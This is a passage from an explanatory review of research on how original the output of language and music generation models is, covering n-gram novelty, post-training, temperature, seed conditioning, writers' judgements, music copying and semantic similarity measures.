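| | OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.62 | 56% | 0.56 |

Before post-training, OLMo's joint score was well below that of the reference answers on both tasks. In poetry, its lines contained slightly more new runs than the references, so its lower score came entirely from lower quality. The story results are less useful for comparing OLMo with people, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories.

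Post-training improved both quality and originality on all three tasks. The gain was largest in poetry, where the tasks closely resemble the instructions used in post-training. The post-trained model clearly beat the references in poetry but remained well behind them on the practical problems. These results come from only one pair of models.

Increasing the model's size mainly improved quality. When OLMo grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, the quality of its story endings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and the quality of its practical solutions rose from 0.28 to 0.46, while the share of new five-token runs barely changed. In poetry, the larger model's lines were more original and about equally good. These results are compatible with Merrill and colleagues' finding that larger models copy more, because a joint score for quality and originality can rise even when originality stays flat or falls slightly.

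Changing how a trained model generates text helped much less. As Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2, the joint score rose because originality increased, then fell because quality collapsed. The best temperature differed between tasks. They also forbade the model to reuse ideas from its earlier answers, to suppress its most likely choices. In the stories, this raised the share of new six-token runs from 68% to 73% but lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.74. Asking for rare and original answers to the practical problems made the answers both worse and less original.

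Showing OLMo 7B particularly original examples before each task worked better. On poetry and practical problems, this slightly improved both originality and quality, though far less than post-training did.

### What do professional writers make of new phrases?

The joint score still counts any unseen run as original. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether readers agree. They asked 26 professional writers to judge individual expressions in short passages of *New Yorker* fiction and in passages that OLMo 7B and OLMo-2 32B had written from summaries of the *New Yorker* passages. An expression counted as creative only if it made sense on its own, fitted the context and seemed original.

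Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be creative, and the odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation of novelty. About 91% of judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions still did not rate them as creative, but the base rate was low, as the writers considered only about 7% of all expressions original. A more serious problem for the measure is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which consists of ordinary word sequences. Its effect comes from the story around it.

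In the models' passages, newer expressions fitted their context less well than familiar ones. With each standard deviation of novelty, the odds that an expression suited its context fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. OLMo-2 is the newer and larger model, so progress on other abilities had not removed the trade-off. In the human passages, newer expressions fitted just as well as familiar ones, so the trade-off is not inevitable, at least for *New Yorker* authors.

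Saakyan and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, which wrote five passages each. The models' expressions had about half the odds of being creative that the human authors' expressions had. GPT-5's phrase about a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel, but a writer judged that it did not fit its context. The sample was too small to establish whether novelty generally lowered the quality of these models' writing. Newer models have since replaced both.

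Few direct measurements of n-gram novelty exist for current commercial models because their developers do not publish the training corpora. Researchers can compare the output with a large collection of web text, but a phrase missing from that collection may still be in the model's training data. Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training increased originality, whereas an earlier study that compared output with general web text found a decrease. They suggest that the results may differ because the two studies used different reference texts.

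### Choosing an idea before writing it

Temperature adds randomness separately at every token, but many kinds of creative writing depend on one choice made at the start. To write a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer must have the last word in mind before writing the first. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses small artificial tasks with this structure, in which valid new answers could be counted exactly.

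In one task, a hidden family tree links each parent to a set of children. Each training example lists two children and then their parent. The model generates examples of the same form, and its score is the share that are valid, different from one another and absent from the training set.

The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. Ordinary next-token training does not encourage this, because both children are already visible when the model learns to predict the parent. The model can look up the parent they share, so it never learns to choose one in advance and has to learn directly which children can follow which. This takes far more examples, since 100 parents with 50 children each have 5,000 parent-child links but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

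Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that combines the ordinary loss with a second one, for which the model must predict all the answer's tokens at once without seeing any of them. This prevents the model from taking the shortcut of using earlier answer tokens to predict later ones. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the combined loss raised the score almost fivefold on the two tasks based on stored links, and the model repeated far fewer training examples. Small transformers gained much less or nothing, but diffusion models of similar size, which also predict many tokens together, did better than transformers trained the ordinary way.

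They also tested a different source of randomness, a meaningless random string called a seed, which they put in front of each training example. At test time, they gave the model new seeds and used greedy decoding, so the seed was the only source of variation. The model still produced varied and valid answers, and scored about as well as or better than models that relied on temperature. They suggest that the seed lets the model settle on one plan and then write its most probable version, instead of keeping many plans open and choosing among them at every token. They say they do not fully understand why arbitrary strings have this effect.

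Seeds made the outputs more varied but did not reduce copying from the training set. They also require special training, whereas anyone can change the temperature of a finished model. On some tasks, seeds outperformed temperature only when sampling was restricted to the most probable tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test seeds on ordinary prose. In a first trial of the training mixture on news summaries, large GPT-2 models produced slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset but showed no consistent gain on another.

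### Originality in generated music

Music is a useful comparison because composers borrow from one another and a recognisable copy may be only a few bars long. In *Measuring When a Music Generation Algorithm Copies Too Much*, Yin, Reuben and colleagues (2022) measured originality as 1 minus the similarity between an excerpt and its closest match in the training set. To compare two excerpts, their program plots each note as a point on a graph of pitch against time, then slides one plot over the other until as many points as possible coincide. For a bar of Mozart and a bar of Haydn, 15 points coincided and the bar with more notes had 19, so the similarity was 15/19, or 0.79, and the originality was 0.21.

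The human baseline came from comparing 50 four-bar excerpts from seven string quartet movements by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven with 64 other movements by the same composers. The excerpts' average originality was 0.699 (95% confidence interval 0.672 to 0.725). Music Transformer, a model that predicts music event by event, was then trained on the 64 movements and generated 30 excerpts at each of several points in training.

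Validation loss was lowest after three epochs, when a developer would normally stop training. The music at that point was poor and often repeated a single note. Its least original excerpt scored 0.488, mostly because Classical quartets also contain repeated notes. By epoch 15, the least original excerpt scored 0.099 and was close to a literal copy of two bars of Beethoven. Average originality fell until epoch 3 and then stayed roughly level, even though the copying became more recognisable. The score does not reflect this change because it weights a repeated note the same as a distinctive melody.

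The evidence on average originality is mixed. In one analysis, the model selected by validation loss scored below the human range throughout its excerpts. In another, average originality stayed largely within the human range during training. In a separate test, the published version of Music Transformer, trained on a much larger set of piano performances, also scored below the human baseline for that music.

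Yin and colleagues conclude that developers should not choose a model by validation loss alone, and recommend checking originality during training. Their results support that conclusion but do not identify a better stopping point, because the early model wrote dull music and the later one copied. A simpler program was sufficiently original by their baseline. It came from work by one of the paper's authors, who co-founded a company with an interest in it.

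Music generators do not necessarily copy their training data. *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) found that two-bar melodies from several whole-song generators were, on average, about as similar to the training set as melodies from real songs kept out of training. These averages could hide an occasional copied tune.

Music also shows why validation loss is a poor guide to originality. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained small transformers on folk tunes and varied their context length. Extending the context from 6 to 336 tokens reduced the loss on unseen tunes by 71%, mostly because the models could copy earlier parts of the same tune. A simple program that only searched for these repeats achieved 94% of the reduction, and the gain disappeared when Fathi overwrote the earlier occurrence.

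Folk tunes normally repeat sections, and in this experiment the software had written out each repeat in full. This repetition within a tune differs from copying the training set, which contained almost none of the longer test passages. In recorded piano performances, where exact repeats are much rarer, the longer context reduced the loss by only 9%. A low validation loss can therefore mean that a model has learned to repeat itself in the right places, and it is a poor measure of whether the melodies are new.

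### Has regularisation been shown to raise novelty?

None of these studies measured how dropout or weight decay affects the novelty of the output. Yin and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because it tested early stopping, which is a form of regularisation. Stopping at the lowest validation loss avoided the most recognisable copies but did not make the music reliably as original as the human baseline.

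The training mixture in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments provides stronger evidence. It resembles the input masking that Xu and colleagues added to next-token training, but it hides every token of the answer instead of a random selection. On the artificial tasks, it both reduced copying and increased the number of valid new outputs, so a change to training can improve novelty without the loss of quality that comes with a higher temperature. It is unknown whether milder masking does the same for prose.

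Methods aimed at verbatim copying have been tested more narrowly. Lee and colleagues reduced 50-token matches by deduplication, which made long runs of text more novel, but they did not report whether shorter phrases also became more novel. Tests of the goldfish loss mostly compared output with particular repeated passages and did not search the whole corpus for phrases from ordinary writing.

Regularisation may make generated text more novel, because an overfitted model gives too much probability to continuations it has seen and too little to plausible alternatives. Correcting this should produce more new phrases when sampling at a temperature of 1. The effect would probably be small in a model that has seen most of its text only once, since such a model overfits little. The experiments on repeated data used corpora small enough to search completely, so measuring novelty there would take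 little computation.

### New wording and new ideas

N-gram novelty cannot distinguish a new thought from a paraphrase of an old one. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore compared meanings. They converted each passage of the output and the training corpus into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the training passages closest to the output, and divided their similarity to the output by the typical similarity for unseen human text. A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the corpus as human writing is, and a higher score means it is less novel.

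They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When SmolLM models continued a human document, the score was about 1. When these models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the corpus. SmolLM2's text followed the same pattern but was slightly less novel.

Correct answers to test questions were more novel when they came from SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters than from those with 1.7 billion. This agrees with the n-gram results, but the two sizes did not answer the same questions correctly. Before instruction tuning, the smaller model gave only 40 correct answers to mathematics problems and the larger one gave 394, so the difference in novelty may partly reflect which problems each could solve.

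Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, also made correct answers more novel. In one of the paper's examples, however, the more novel answer was also the more misleading one. The question was what happens if you swallow gum. The original model's answer, that it is not harmful, received a similarity score of 4.88. The tuned model's answer, a warning about a blocked digestive system, scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through the body.

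Mathematics allows a cleaner test of new ideas, because a correct proof of an open conjecture cannot be a copy of an earlier proof. In late 2026, AI models proved several conjectures that had been open for decades, so they did more than reassemble stored passages.

An n-gram count would capture little of the novelty in a new proof, since the proof can consist largely of phrases that mathematicians use every day. A model can also find a new proof and still have memorised other text, such as a famous novel, well enough to recite it.

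Software can check proofs written in a formal language, so a developer can use model settings that generate many errors along with the occasional new idea. If only one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct new proof, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the checker can discard the incorrect ones. Fiction has no such checker, and the model judges that Saakyan and colleagues tried were especially poor at finding phrases that did not fit their context, so a person still has to read the drafts.
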